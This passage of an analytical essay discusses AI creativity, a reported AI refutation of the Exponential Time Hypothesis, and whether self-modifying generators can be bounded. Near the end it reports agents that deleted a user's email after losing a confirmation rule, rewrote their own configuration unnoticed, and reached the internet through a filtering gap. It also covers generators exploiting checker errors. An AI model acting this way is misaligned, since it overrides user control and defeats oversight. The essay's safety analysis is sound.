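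The "transformative" label also depends on the description. Counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard technique, and the base model's pretraining data may include many examples of it. It is new only relative to the 1,000 training problems. In Wiggins's terms, the rules of mathematics stay the same, but the model must use a different *T*.

### Can the base model's reach serve as a bound?

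The problems a base model solves in testing do not set a limit on what it can solve after reinforcement learning. After training, the maze model solved every five-step maze in the test, although the base model had failed at all of them with 1,024 attempts each. Evidence from mathematics shows that RLVR often adds little to the range of problems a model can solve, but a bound would have to hold in every case, and the maze result is an exception.

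Testing the base model more thoroughly would help only up to a point. Suppose a developer wants to know whether training could teach a model an unwanted skill that the base model shows in 1 of 10,000 attempts. A test with 1,024 attempts will probably miss it. If training rewarded the skill, and the numbers from the chest game applied, a run with 400,000 attempts would have roughly even odds of getting the model to use it regularly.

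The test is more useful as a forecast. If the developer can estimate how often the base model shows the skill, how many attempts training will include and whether the reward favours the skill, they can estimate how likely the model is to learn it. The estimate could be too low if the model learns the skill from similar tasks, as it did with the tool it had never tried.

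## Have AI discoveries been transformational?

A language model can learn a new skill without producing an idea that changes how people think about a subject. In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) accept that AI agents (language models run in a loop, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last) already produce valuable, novel and surprising work. They argue, however, that none of this work is transformational, and that such agents cannot produce transformational work through the current approach.

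### The case against transformational agents

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model chooses each action by predicting what is likely to come next, so it follows the accepted patterns of a domain.
2. An agent's developers usually choose its tools, and those tools reflect what people already think about the domain.
3. Some agents can write new tools, which could in theory change the space. But the same language model writes them, so they fill gaps in the space and do not transform it.
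4. Transformation requires altering or dropping one of the dimensions that define a domain, and no agent has done this so far.

Predicting likely words does not confine a model to familiar ideas. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, each of which had a 90% chance of coming next. The probability of the whole text is

0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶

A model can produce a text in which no single step is unusual, even though it would almost never write the same text twice. Similarly, a long proof can reach a surprising conclusion through lines that each follow naturally from the last. Which continuations are likely also depends on the prompt. If a user asks for a solution that breaks a certain assumption, breaking it becomes the likely continuation.

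Franceschelli and Musolesi allow one exception, for models that fine-tuning has pushed away from human patterns. That exception is large, because developers now train most leading models with reinforcement learning. This training often narrows a model's outputs, but it also taught one model to solve mazes that the model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts.

The point about tools holds for a calculator or a flight-booking service, but it is weaker for a programming language, which many agents have and which can express any procedure a computer can run. Kekulé didn't need a new instrument to come up with the ring structure of benzene.

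Franceschelli and Musolesi describe a "conundrum" in which agents write their own tools to overcome human limits but remain subject to those limits. Being subject to human limits doesn't rule out transformation, since all of Boden's examples of it came from humans. Franceschelli and Musolesi also treat writing a tool as a single action, but an agent can run the tool, see it fail and rewrite it many times. The error messages come from the computer, not from the model's predictions of what people usually write.

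Franceschelli and Musolesi distinguish interpolation (looking between known examples) and extrapolation (looking beyond them) from hyperpolation, which goes outside the dimensions the examples share. Someone who has heard melodies of three and five notes interpolates by writing one with four notes, extrapolates by writing one with seven, and hyperpolates by playing two notes at once. They also say that language models reason by induction and deduction but do not invent new laws to explain evidence. For example, GPT-5.2 derived a new formula in theoretical physics from a pattern in simpler expressions, which they consider closer to induction.

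This is a fair description of the results they discuss, but it covers only what agents had done by early 2026 and doesn't prove what agents can do. It is also somewhat inconsistent with their own method, since they say that the output alone is enough to identify which form of creativity produced it, yet most of their argument concerns the process.

They think that testing for transformational creativity may be impossible. One existing test trains a system on examples in *n* dimensions and then tests it in *n* + 1, but designing such a test for every domain would itself take transformational creativity. They expect that people would have to recognise it when it appeared, for instance if agents invented a new programming paradigm. This seems right, since whether something is transformational also depends on how one describes the space. But if testing is impossible, it also can't show that agents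 lack the ability.

### Asking a model to change the rules

Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani (2025), in *Universe of Thoughts*, tried to produce transformation on demand. Their method separates a task's fixed requirements, *H*, from the rules and assumptions, *R*, that a solution may change. For a problem *P*, the allowed solutions are

*S*(*P*, *H*, *R*) = {*s* : *s* addresses *P* and satisfies both *H* and *R*}

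The method has three versions, one for each of Boden's kinds of creativity. The combinational version borrows a mechanism from an unfamiliar field. The exploratory version changes earlier solutions while keeping *R* fixed. The transformational version prompts the model for a different rule set, *R*′, and then for a solution that satisfies *H* and *R*′. It keeps a rule change only if the task's core difficulty stays the same and the new rules allow a meaningfully different set of solutions.

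One task is to design a traffic policy for a one-lane bridge. *H* might require that cars never meet head-on, while *R* might include the assumption that drivers arrive whenever they like. Without that assumption, a solution could let drivers book a crossing time. The other two tasks are to reduce peak electricity demand without cutting off critical uses, and to increase contact between social groups while protecting privacy, inclusivity and safety.

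The three versions and the four baselines all used GPT-4o. One baseline was a single prompt, one asked for step-by-step reasoning, and two searched through several lines of reasoning. Each method gave ten answers per task. Ten PhD students and another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the answers, and the creativity score was the average of novelty and usefulness. The transformational version did best on the bridge and electricity tasks, while the combinational version had its best relative result on the social one.

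These results are encouraging but limited. Ten answers to each of three tasks is a small sample, and Suzuki and Banaei-Kashani designed the tasks to have few constraints, which leaves plenty of room for changing rules. They also tried HypoArena, an independent benchmark, using 100 tasks that ask for scientific hypotheses. With the model Qwen3-14B, the exploratory version came first of the seven methods. It won 32.7% of its comparisons, against 25.5% for the runner-up. (If every pair of methods met equally often, win rates this low mean that nearly half the comparisons had no winner.)

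On HypoArena, the transformational version sometimes found a meaningful rule change but then wrote a final hypothesis that ignored the change's consequences. Making the model reason through those consequences helped substantially.

In Wiggins's terms, this is a search at the meta-level. It shows that a language model can drop an assumption when told to, which counts against the claim that a model can only follow a domain's accepted patterns. But the idea of doing so came from the researchers' instructions. Franceschelli and Musolesi observe that the most creative outputs currently depend on careful prompting, so they could reasonably give the researchers much of the credit.

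### Grading agents by Boden's categories

In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) looked for transformation in agents that had not been told to produce it. The agents built machine-learning models for ten past competitions on the website Kaggle, with up to ten attempts per run. The graders compared each attempt with all earlier ones in the same run. The examples below come from the instructions for the automated grader, GPT-5.

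| Grade | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Routine | Slightly lowering the learning rate |
| 1 | Combinational | A new mix of parts from earlier attempts |
| 2 | Exploratory | A larger network of the same type |
| 3 | Hybrid | A new mix plus a new part, in one step |
| 4 | Transformational | Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer |

The paper does not report how often an attempt received a 4, but it does report that grades fell as runs went on, for both agents and humans. In AIRA-Dojo, one of the two agent frameworks, the average dropped below 1 within the first few attempts, so fewer than a quarter of the grades at that stage could have been 4s.

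A count of 4s would be hard to interpret anyway. GPT-5 is instructed to give the first attempt in every run a 4 by convention, because there is nothing to compare it with. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer also earns a 4, though engineers do this all the time. Like the "transformative" label on OMEGA's problems, a 4 is relative to a very small history.

The grading was moderately reliable. Three trained annotators graded 300 attempts, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.724. On this measure, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised it, advised drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. The rank correlation between GPT-5's grades and the human grades was 0.732. Both figures cover the whole scale, so they don't show how consistently the annotators or GPT-5 recognised a 4.

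Bhushan and colleagues also compared the agents' solutions with between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions per competition, using a separate novelty scale from 0 (derivative) to 4 (fundamentally novel). Agents running GPT-5 averaged 1.42, while human gold medallists averaged 0.74. But only 21% of the GPT-5 runs did well enough to earn a medal. Solutions written for a different competition averaged 2.39, so a solution can score high on this scale because it is irrelevant to the task.

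In one run, an agent classifying diseases of cassava leaves reached the maximum novelty score of 4 on its fourth attempt. It spent the rest of the run refining that approach, and its accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row. The solution was fundamentally novel on the paper's scale, but it was not very good. The agents used GPT-5 and the smaller Qwen3-32B, both from 2025, so these results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

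### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A much stronger candidate appeared in October 2026, when AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), an assumption about how hard certain puzzles are.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether *n* switches can be set to satisfy every rule in a list. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. Ten switches have 1,024 possible combinations, and each extra switch doubles the number. Researchers had found algorithms that were faster than trying every combination, but their running time still grew exponentially.

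Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that this was unavoidable. They hypothesized that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest puzzles with *n* switches. If *c* were 0.1, for instance, every ten extra switches would double this minimum.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explained the refutation in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch. OpenAI's algorithm takes 2 to the power of, at most, a constant times

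*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)

(multiplied by a factor that matters much less). Ignoring the constant and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 0.75*n* when *n* is 2⁶⁴, 0.5*n* when *n* is 2²⁵⁶ and 0.0625*n* when *n* is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. It shrinks very slowly as a share of *n*, but it eventually falls below *cn* for any positive *c*, so the hypothesis is false. SETH, a stronger version of the hypothesis, is therefore also false.

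OpenAI published a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute ETH. Lean is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. Anthropic released its own paper soon afterwards. According to 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), Anthropic's paper credits an internal Claude model with finding the core algorithm without human intervention.

None of this helps anyone solve real puzzles faster. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's best algorithm tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (switches and rules), which would make it too large for any computer to store.

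### What the refutation changed

ETH mattered because researchers used it to show that other problems were hard. For example, if ETH is true, then checking every group of *k* people is essentially the best possible way to find *k* people in a social network who are all friends with each other. Theorems like this are still correct because they are conditional on ETH, but they no longer give any reason to believe their conclusions. Fortnow points out that the conclusions may still be true. The new algorithm also does not improve on existing methods for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities.

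Complexity theorists knew that ETH was only an assumption. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published notes from two years earlier saying that people believed it because many researchers had failed to find a faster algorithm and because it seemed true. Fortnow had written in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that nobody could be completely confident in assumptions such as SETH, but that computer scientists would probably not disprove them soon.

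Fortnow's account does not use Boden's categories, so classifying the refutation requires analysis. One way is to take *R* to be the rules of Lean, which determine which strings of symbols count as proofs. The discovery did not change these rules, so on this reading the refutation was already in the conceptual space and finding it was exploration.

Alternatively, *R* could be what complexity theorists assumed about their subject. On this reading, *R* ruled out an algorithm this fast, much as chemists' assumptions before 1865 ruled out ring-shaped molecules, so the discovery was transformational. It was also transformative in Espírito Santo and colleagues' sense, with the theorists as the learners, whether or not anything changed inside the AI models.

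By Taylor's criteria, the result was expansive, which is between exploratory and transformational. Theorists had to change their model of which algorithms exist, but they already had the concept of an algorithm that beats exponential time, since ETH was the claim that 3-SAT has no such algorithm. The result would be transformational only if the proof's method needed a concept that theorists had lacked.

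They may not have to change much else. Gasarch suggests replacing ETH with a weaker assumption, that for some *c* between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*ᶜ) steps. The new algorithm doesn't contradict this, because its exponent eventually exceeds *n*ᶜ for any *c* below 1. Kekulé similarly dropped the assumption that the molecule was a string but kept the rules about bonds.

Franceschelli and Musolesi could accept all this and keep their position, because they grant that language models can prove new theorems from established premises, and a refutation of ETH is such a theorem. But their suggestion that agents remain subject to human limits looks less convincing now that models have settled a question that experts had left open for 27 years.

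### Was the method new?

There is little evidence about the method. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026) reports that Impagliazzo, who helped check OpenAI's result, found the first version "completely unreadable", and that the team rewrote it before publication. The ideas may have been unfamiliar, or the model may just have explained them badly. Within two days of the announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs. This suggests that experts could follow the argument using concepts they already had, but it isn't strong evidence against transformation, since the benzene ring was also easy to draw once someone had thought of it.

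Experts called the approach in OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem, "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Neither word implies that it was a new kind of mathematics. In *ai solves 50 year old maths problem*, the maths writer Adam Spencer says there is "no new maths" in OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks, because the main idea dates from the 1970s and the AI agents "just worked harder".

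Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that experts may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. He expects language models to keep finding easy solutions to some of these problems. If this is part of what happened with ETH, the hypothesis limited what people found by affecting where they searched, while the models may have been more likely to try approaches that people avoided. That would make the discovery transformational for the community even if every technique in the proof was old.

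Not all hard problems are like this. When OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems earlier in October, Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved fewer than 10% of the problems it was given. Some of the rest may need ideas nobody has had yet. The most famous one, P versus NP, asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), written a week after the post on the refutation, Fortnow still believed that it needs new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own.

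A reader of Computational Complexity (2026) had suggested in September that the eventual proof might be just a very long string of characters that Lean accepts, with nothing extremely surprising in it. Fortnow agreed that it would be a long string, but replied that it would have to be surprising because the usual tools won't work. An AI proof of that kind would be better evidence of transformation than the refutation of ETH, because experts have said in advance that existing methods are not enough. They could be wrong about that too, as they were about 3-SAT, and someone would have to read the proof to find out.

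## Can a generator that changes its own space still be bounded?

If an AI ever settles P versus NP with a new kind of mathematics, Lean will still be able to check the proof. Experts may have to change how they think about computation, but the rules for what counts as a proof will stay the same. So a generator can change one set of rules while another stays fixed, and the fixed set may bound its outputs.

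### All the spaces put together

The toy style's *R* forbids repeated notes. In other words, it forbids four of the 16 possible pairs of neighbouring notes: A–A, B–B, C–C and D–D. Now suppose a generator can rewrite *R* to forbid any selection of the 16 pairs, and makes only melodies that its current *R* allows. Each pair is either forbidden or allowed, so the number of possible rule sets is

2¹⁶ = 65,536

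Many of the moves from one rule set to another make new melodies possible, so this generator is transformational in Boden's sense.

All 65,536 spaces together still contain only 256 melodies. The most permissive rule set forbids nothing and allows every four-note melody on A, B, C and D, and the other rule sets only take some of these away. If *S* is the set of all rule sets the generator can ever adopt, its outputs lie in the union

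⋃ ⟦*R*⟧(*U*), taken over every *R* in *S*

Someone can work this out before the generator starts, without knowing which rule sets it will adopt or in what order.

The union can also be a useful bound. Suppose the generator can change its rules for the other 12 pairs but can never lift the ban on repeats. It has 2¹² = 4,096 possible rule sets, and the union of the melodies they allow is the original 108, so the bound is as tight as it would be if the rules could not change.

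Keeping each space small doesn't have the same effect. Suppose every rule set must allow only three pairs and forbid the other 13. There are 560 such rule sets, and none allows more than eight melodies. But a four-note melody contains only three pairs, so every melody fits at least one rule set, and together the rule sets allow all 256 melodies. Someone who inspected the generator on one day would see a very narrow style and might badly underestimate what it could make over a year.

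Changes to *T* need more care, because a generator may change its *T* halfway through a melody. Suppose one *T* only moves by step and another only holds notes. Used separately, they reach 16 and 4 melodies, or 20 altogether. If the generator can switch between them from note to note, it can reach 68, including new ones such as A–A–B–C. A correct bound therefore has to include artefacts that one version of the generator starts and another finishes.

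### When a rule set can be any program

A list of forbidden pairs is a very limited language for rules. If *L* is a full programming language, a rule set can be any program that accepts some texts and rejects others. For every text, some program accepts only that text, so the union of all the spaces contains every text.

The bound is then everything a computer can output. This is true but useless, because it excludes no finite text. It excludes only things like an endless list that correctly states, for every program, whether that program ever stops.

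Limiting the length of the programs doesn't help much. There are 2¹⁰⁰¹ − 1 programs of up to 1,000 bits. If each prints at most one text, together they can print fewer than one in 2⁹⁹⁹ of the possible 2,000-bit texts. But most of the texts they can't print are useless random noise. The programs can probably still print a short harmful message, because one of them can contain it.

POET's eight numbers are closer to the list of pairs, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrite themselves in a full programming language.

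### Rewriting the language of the rules

A system might also rewrite the language it uses for its rules. Suppose the melody generator learns to forbid particular triples of notes as well as pairs. There are 64 triples, so this multiplies the number of possible rule sets by 2⁶⁴, but the union still contains 256 melodies. If the generator learns to add a fifth note, E, the union grows to 5⁴ = 625. If it can keep adding notes, the union has no limit. So a new rule language changes the bound only if it can describe new artefacts.

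A designer could fix a rule that limits how the system changes its language, such as a maximum of eight notes to choose from. Together, the languages it can reach then contain 8⁴ = 4,096 four-note melodies. But if the system can change that rule too, the designer needs another rule to limit those changes, and so on.

Taylor points out that a hard-coded mechanism for changing a process can change it only in hard-coded ways. If the system carries out the process itself, as living things do when they copy their genes, then the ways the process can change may also evolve. Taylor treats hard-coding as a limitation because he wants evolution to continue without end, but it is an advantage for someone who wants to bound what the system can produce.

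On a computer, the regress stops at the hardware. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a self-rewriting program with the equation

*s*(*t*) = *F*(*s*(*t* − 1), *Env*(*t* − 1))

Here *s* is the contents of the computer's memory, including the program, and *Env* is the state of its surroundings. *F* is the fixed rule that takes the hardware from one step to the next. The program can overwrite itself completely but cannot change *F*, so some level is always fixed. But the hardware can usually run any program that fits in memory, so *F* alone rarely provides a useful bound.

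The equation also includes the surroundings, which can provide new possibilities. Taylor's example was that trading agents with access to the internet might discover new sources of data there.

New input can break a bound even when the generator's rules stay the same. Suppose a generator builds melodies only from pairs of adjacent notes found in a library of existing melodies. If no melody in the library repeats a note twice in a row, the generator's melodies won't either. But if the generator can add melodies from the internet to its library, it may start repeating notes once it finds a melody that does. The generator is no more transformational than before, but the proof about its outputs assumed a fixed library.

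### Bounds that survive a change of rules

An output format can stay fixed whatever changes inside the generator. DeLeNoX's format rules out rings, and would still do so if DeLeNoX could rewrite its whole program, provided that separate software turned its 25 columns into the picture.

Resource limits can also hold after a generator changes itself, although limits on output are more dependable than limits on time. A program that makes itself ten times as fast can do ten times as much in a day, but a 1,000-character limit enforced by other software allows the same set of texts however fast the program becomes.

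A third possibility is to check every output. Suppose a fixed checker, *V*, accepts or rejects each finished artefact, and only accepted artefacts leave the system. Everything that leaves is then in the set

{*x* : *V* accepts *x*}

The argument doesn't depend on how the generator works, so no change to the generator can invalidate it. This is why even an AI using entirely new mathematics couldn't get an invalid proof past Lean, as long as Lean has no bugs.

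Mistakes in a checker matter more if the generator can learn from them. Suppose *V* wrongly accepts one in a million bad outputs. A generator that makes 1,000 bad outputs at random has about a 0.1% chance of getting one through. A generator that changes its methods according to what *V* accepts may find the mistake and exploit it repeatedly.

These bounds hold only while the system cannot alter them. *Position* (Sheth, Wehner et al., 2026), which argues that safety work must come before the deployment of open-ended AI agents, describes two reported failures of agents running on the software OpenClaw. One agent had an instruction to ask for confirmation before acting. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed the contents and lost the instruction. The agent then began deleting its user's email, and the user could not stop it remotely. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that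 added new instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. In both cases, the limits were text that the system could remove or rewrite.

A limit outside the agent's own files can also fail. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent reached the public internet through a gap in network filtering, which the company's safety case had assumed it couldn't do.

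### A proof before every change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has a much stricter condition for changing itself than any of the self-editing systems of 2025 and 2026. It works as follows:

1. The machine starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its initial software and what its designers know about its surroundings. They also define a utility function, which measures how well the machine can expect to do in the rest of its lifetime.
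2. The search program tries out methods of writing proofs. Only a few built-in instructions can add a line to a proof, and they add only axioms, valid inferences and direct observations of the machine's memory.
3. The machine looks for a proof that switching to a particular new program now has higher utility than continuing with the old one.
4. If it finds such a proof in time, it switches. The new program can replace any of the software, including the part that searches for proofs.

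In step 3, continuing with the old program includes the chance of finding a better replacement later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each switch is better than waiting for an alternative, given the utility function and assuming the axioms are consistent.

The design also deals with the regress, because the value of a new program depends on everything it will do, including how it will later change itself. A single proof of that value therefore covers the later changes too, and Schmidhuber describes the meta-levels as "collapsed into one".

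However, a proof of higher utility does not bound the machine's outputs. If the utility function ignores passwords, the machine may adopt a program that reveals one. Even if revealing a password lowers expected utility, the new program's other benefits may outweigh the loss. The machine can also stop requiring proofs if it proves that doing so is worthwhile.

To get a bound, the machine would instead need to prove that each new program produces only outputs in a set *B* of acceptable outputs. Suppose the first program stays in *B*, and a fixed proof checker lets a new program run only if it comes with a proof that it also stays in *B*. As with the necklaces, every program in the series then stays in *B*, however many changes there are. If *B* is the set of melodies without repeats, the checker easily passes a change that adds leaps of two, because a leap always changes the note. A change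 that adds held notes fails, because there is no correct proof that the new program stays in *B*.

This checker should stay outside the part the machine can rewrite, because otherwise the machine would also have to prove that its future proofs will be reliable. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because no consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

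The axioms also have to describe the real hardware. A designer who wrote axioms for the evolved circuit at Sussex would probably have left out the nearby computer monitor, so any proof about the circuit's behaviour could have been wrong.

Finally, the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove to be one. Schmidhuber isn't worried, because he thinks humans can't do much without a proof either. But people adopt unproven improvements all the time after testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved this way, although it had no guarantee about what its agents would do on other tasks.

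### Creativity against control

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, ask whether anyone can constrain an open-ended search so that its outputs are safe. They doubt that this will be easy, because the designer influences the results only indirectly. Someone training an image classifier can reward accurate classification, but someone hoping to evolve intelligence may reward only survival and reproduction, then wait to see what evolves. The result can even act against what was rewarded, as when natural selection favoured reproduction but produced humans, who use birth control.

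They compare the designer's job to regulating an economy, and give examples of how such interventions turn out. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But people trying to increase honey production ended up with "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without solving the problem they were brought in for.

These examples show how hard it is to predict or steer a complicated system, but they don't show that its outputs have no bound. The cane toads remained toads, but people failed to foresee and limit their effects on other species.

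Ecoffet and colleagues also ask how a search can find good solutions without ever testing a catastrophic one. This is a more serious problem for the methods above, because a robot may have to try a movement to find out whether it causes damage, and checking only the final result would be too late. Each trial therefore has to count as an output, and the checker has to judge each movement before the robot makes it. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest starting with a small version of the problem, such as discovering as many new ways of moving as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall.

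They offer few confident recommendations, and leave open whether it is possible to resolve the tension between creativity and control.

Sheth and colleagues argue that open-ended systems are unpredictable by definition. They use a definition from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. An observer watches a system's outputs until time *t* and then tries to predict the output at a later time *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the size of the error. The system keeps producing novelty if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is some still later *T*′ with

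E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

The E stands for the average over any randomness. If an observer stops learning, there will always be later outputs that are harder to predict. The outputs must also be learnable, meaning that an observer who has seen more of them predicts later ones with smaller errors. Random static on a television fails this test because once an observer has learned that it is random, there is nothing more to learn.

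An unpredictable system can still have a bound. Sheth and colleagues conclude that it is hard to foresee whether later outputs will be harmful, and this is true of many harms. But Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as open-ended, because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and that experts could learn from, and all its moves were still legal, as Deep Blue's were.

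Sheth and colleagues make a stronger point about certification, that a system that passes a safety assessment today may produce something much worse after it has changed. Suppose someone examines 1,000 melodies from the stepwise generator and finds no repeats. If the generator then learns to hold notes, those results are little help in predicting its later melodies. Checking each new melody for repeats would still work, but there is no such check for bad advice or a misleading scientific claim. For these, the repeated assessment they recommend may be the best anyone can do.

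They also suggest keeping exploration close to behaviour known to be safe, and limiting how much one output may differ from the last. Only the first of these limits where the generator can end up. A generator whose melodies may differ from A–B–C–D in at most one note can produce only 13 melodies, including A–B–C–D itself. If it only has to stay this close to its previous melody, it can reach any of the 256 melodies in four steps, though limiting the size of each step does give people more time to notice a problem.

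Some people think constraints on open-ended systems will either fail or remove the benefits. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early analysis of the risks, not broad restrictions on development. This is a reasonable answer to the worry about lost benefits, but it doesn't show that the constraints will work.

### Can anyone list the uses of a screwdriver?

The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman has a different reason for thinking that nobody can state the possibilities in advance. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), he argues that the uses of a screwdriver are indefinite in number and have no natural order, so no algorithm can list them. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) adds that we can't deduce one use of an object from another. For example, we can't deduce that an engine block can crack open coconuts from knowing that it makes a good paperweight.

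Old parts can also acquire new uses through evolution. In *Physics and Five Problems in the Philosophy of Mind* (2009), Kauffman gives the example of bones in a fish's jaw whose descendants came to be used for hearing. He argues that we can't assign probabilities to such possibilities because we don't know the full set of them. By contrast, we can list all 1,024 outcomes of ten coin tosses before we start. *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012) concludes more generally that evolution's space of possibilities itself changes in ways that nobody can state beforehand.

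The argument about order is not convincing as it stands. English sentences have no single natural order either, but a computer could list every string of letters, starting with the shortest. That list would include every English description of a use for a screwdriver. The hard part is picking out the uses that work, since some depend on things that don't exist yet, as "prop up a phone" did in 1800. Similarly, programs are easy to list, but no general method can sort them by what they do.

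Kauffman's claim also depends on whether the space consists of objects or of their uses. *Biocosmology* (2022) counts a biosphere as possible if some arrangement of its parts would produce it, even if it could never arise in practice. The paper also holds that nobody can write deterministic laws that predict how biological complexity will develop. These positions are compatible because one can describe a set of arrangements without knowing what each will do.

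If the argument is about uses, it applies equally to exploratory generators. A factory that makes one model of screwdriver has a reachable set with a single member. Even if its rules never change, nobody can list everything people will do with the screwdrivers.

The 256 toy melodies could also encode computer files. Computers store files as bytes, each of which has 256 possible values, so someone could match each melody to a byte value and send any file, including a stolen password or a computer virus, as a series of melodies. The bound of 256 melodies is still correct, and the generator may be purely exploratory, but the bound doesn't limit what the melodies can mean to a listener who has the code.

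Natural selection keeps organisms whose parts turn out to be useful, so a new use for a part affects which organisms exist later. A screwdriver factory, by contrast, goes on making the same screwdriver whatever its customers do with it. If a generator adapts to how people use its outputs, unforeseen uses can influence what it makes next, but they still can't take it outside a fixed output format.

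### What a bound costs

A bound can exclude valuable outputs as well as unwanted ones. Suppose the valuable melodies are again those that begin and end on the same note. Of the 256 melodies, 64 do this, but a bound that forbids playing the same note twice in a row would allow only 24 of them.

| | Valuable | Not valuable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed by the ban on repeats | 24 | 84 | 108 |
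| Excluded by the ban on repeats | 40 | 108 | 148 |
| All melodies | 64 | 192 | 256 |

The ban removes 63% of the valuable melodies and 56% of the others. As a way of finding valuable melodies, it is slightly worse than discarding melodies at random, so it makes sense only if repeats do some harm of their own. Suppose every melody with a repeat does harm *h*, every valuable melody brings a benefit *v*, and the generator would otherwise make each of the 256 melodies once. The ban is worthwhile if

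148*h* > 40*v*

or if *h* is more than about 27% of *v*. If a repeated note is merely a little dull, the ban probably costs too much. If it would damage the listener's hearing, the ban is well worth having.

The loss is harder to estimate in real systems, because nobody knows what the excluded outputs would have been. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency controls what they study and what they can tell each other. The free society will probably make faster progress, but it may also discover and publish better ways to make weapons.

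Hughes and colleagues give AdA, a DeepMind agent, as an example of a system limited by the tasks it learns from. AdA learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. Its new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, partly because the tasks were not varied enough and partly because its neural network was too small. Even a very large fixed space of tasks can therefore limit a system fairly quickly.

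Sheth and colleagues think safety, speed and novelty form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two makes the third worse. They cite OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills for agents, which grew to more than 5,400 entries within about 60 days of launch, while a security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows growth outpaced security in one case, but not that it always must. A faster checker that accepted the same outputs, for instance, could increase speed without reducing safety or novelty. Their suggestion to accept more risk in art and games than in medicine or robotics is sensible where the trade-off does exist.

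A changing space doesn't rule out a useful bound, and a fixed space doesn't guarantee one. Here is an example of each combination:

| | Useful bound available | No useful bound available |
|---|---|---|
| **Space fixed** | A chess program that removes illegal moves before it plays: every move is legal | A language model that samples from its full vocabulary: any text is possible |
| **Space changing** | A melody generator that rewrites its rules but can never lift the ban on repeats: every melody is one of 108 | An agent that can rewrite all its own code in a general-purpose language, with open internet access and no check on its outputs |
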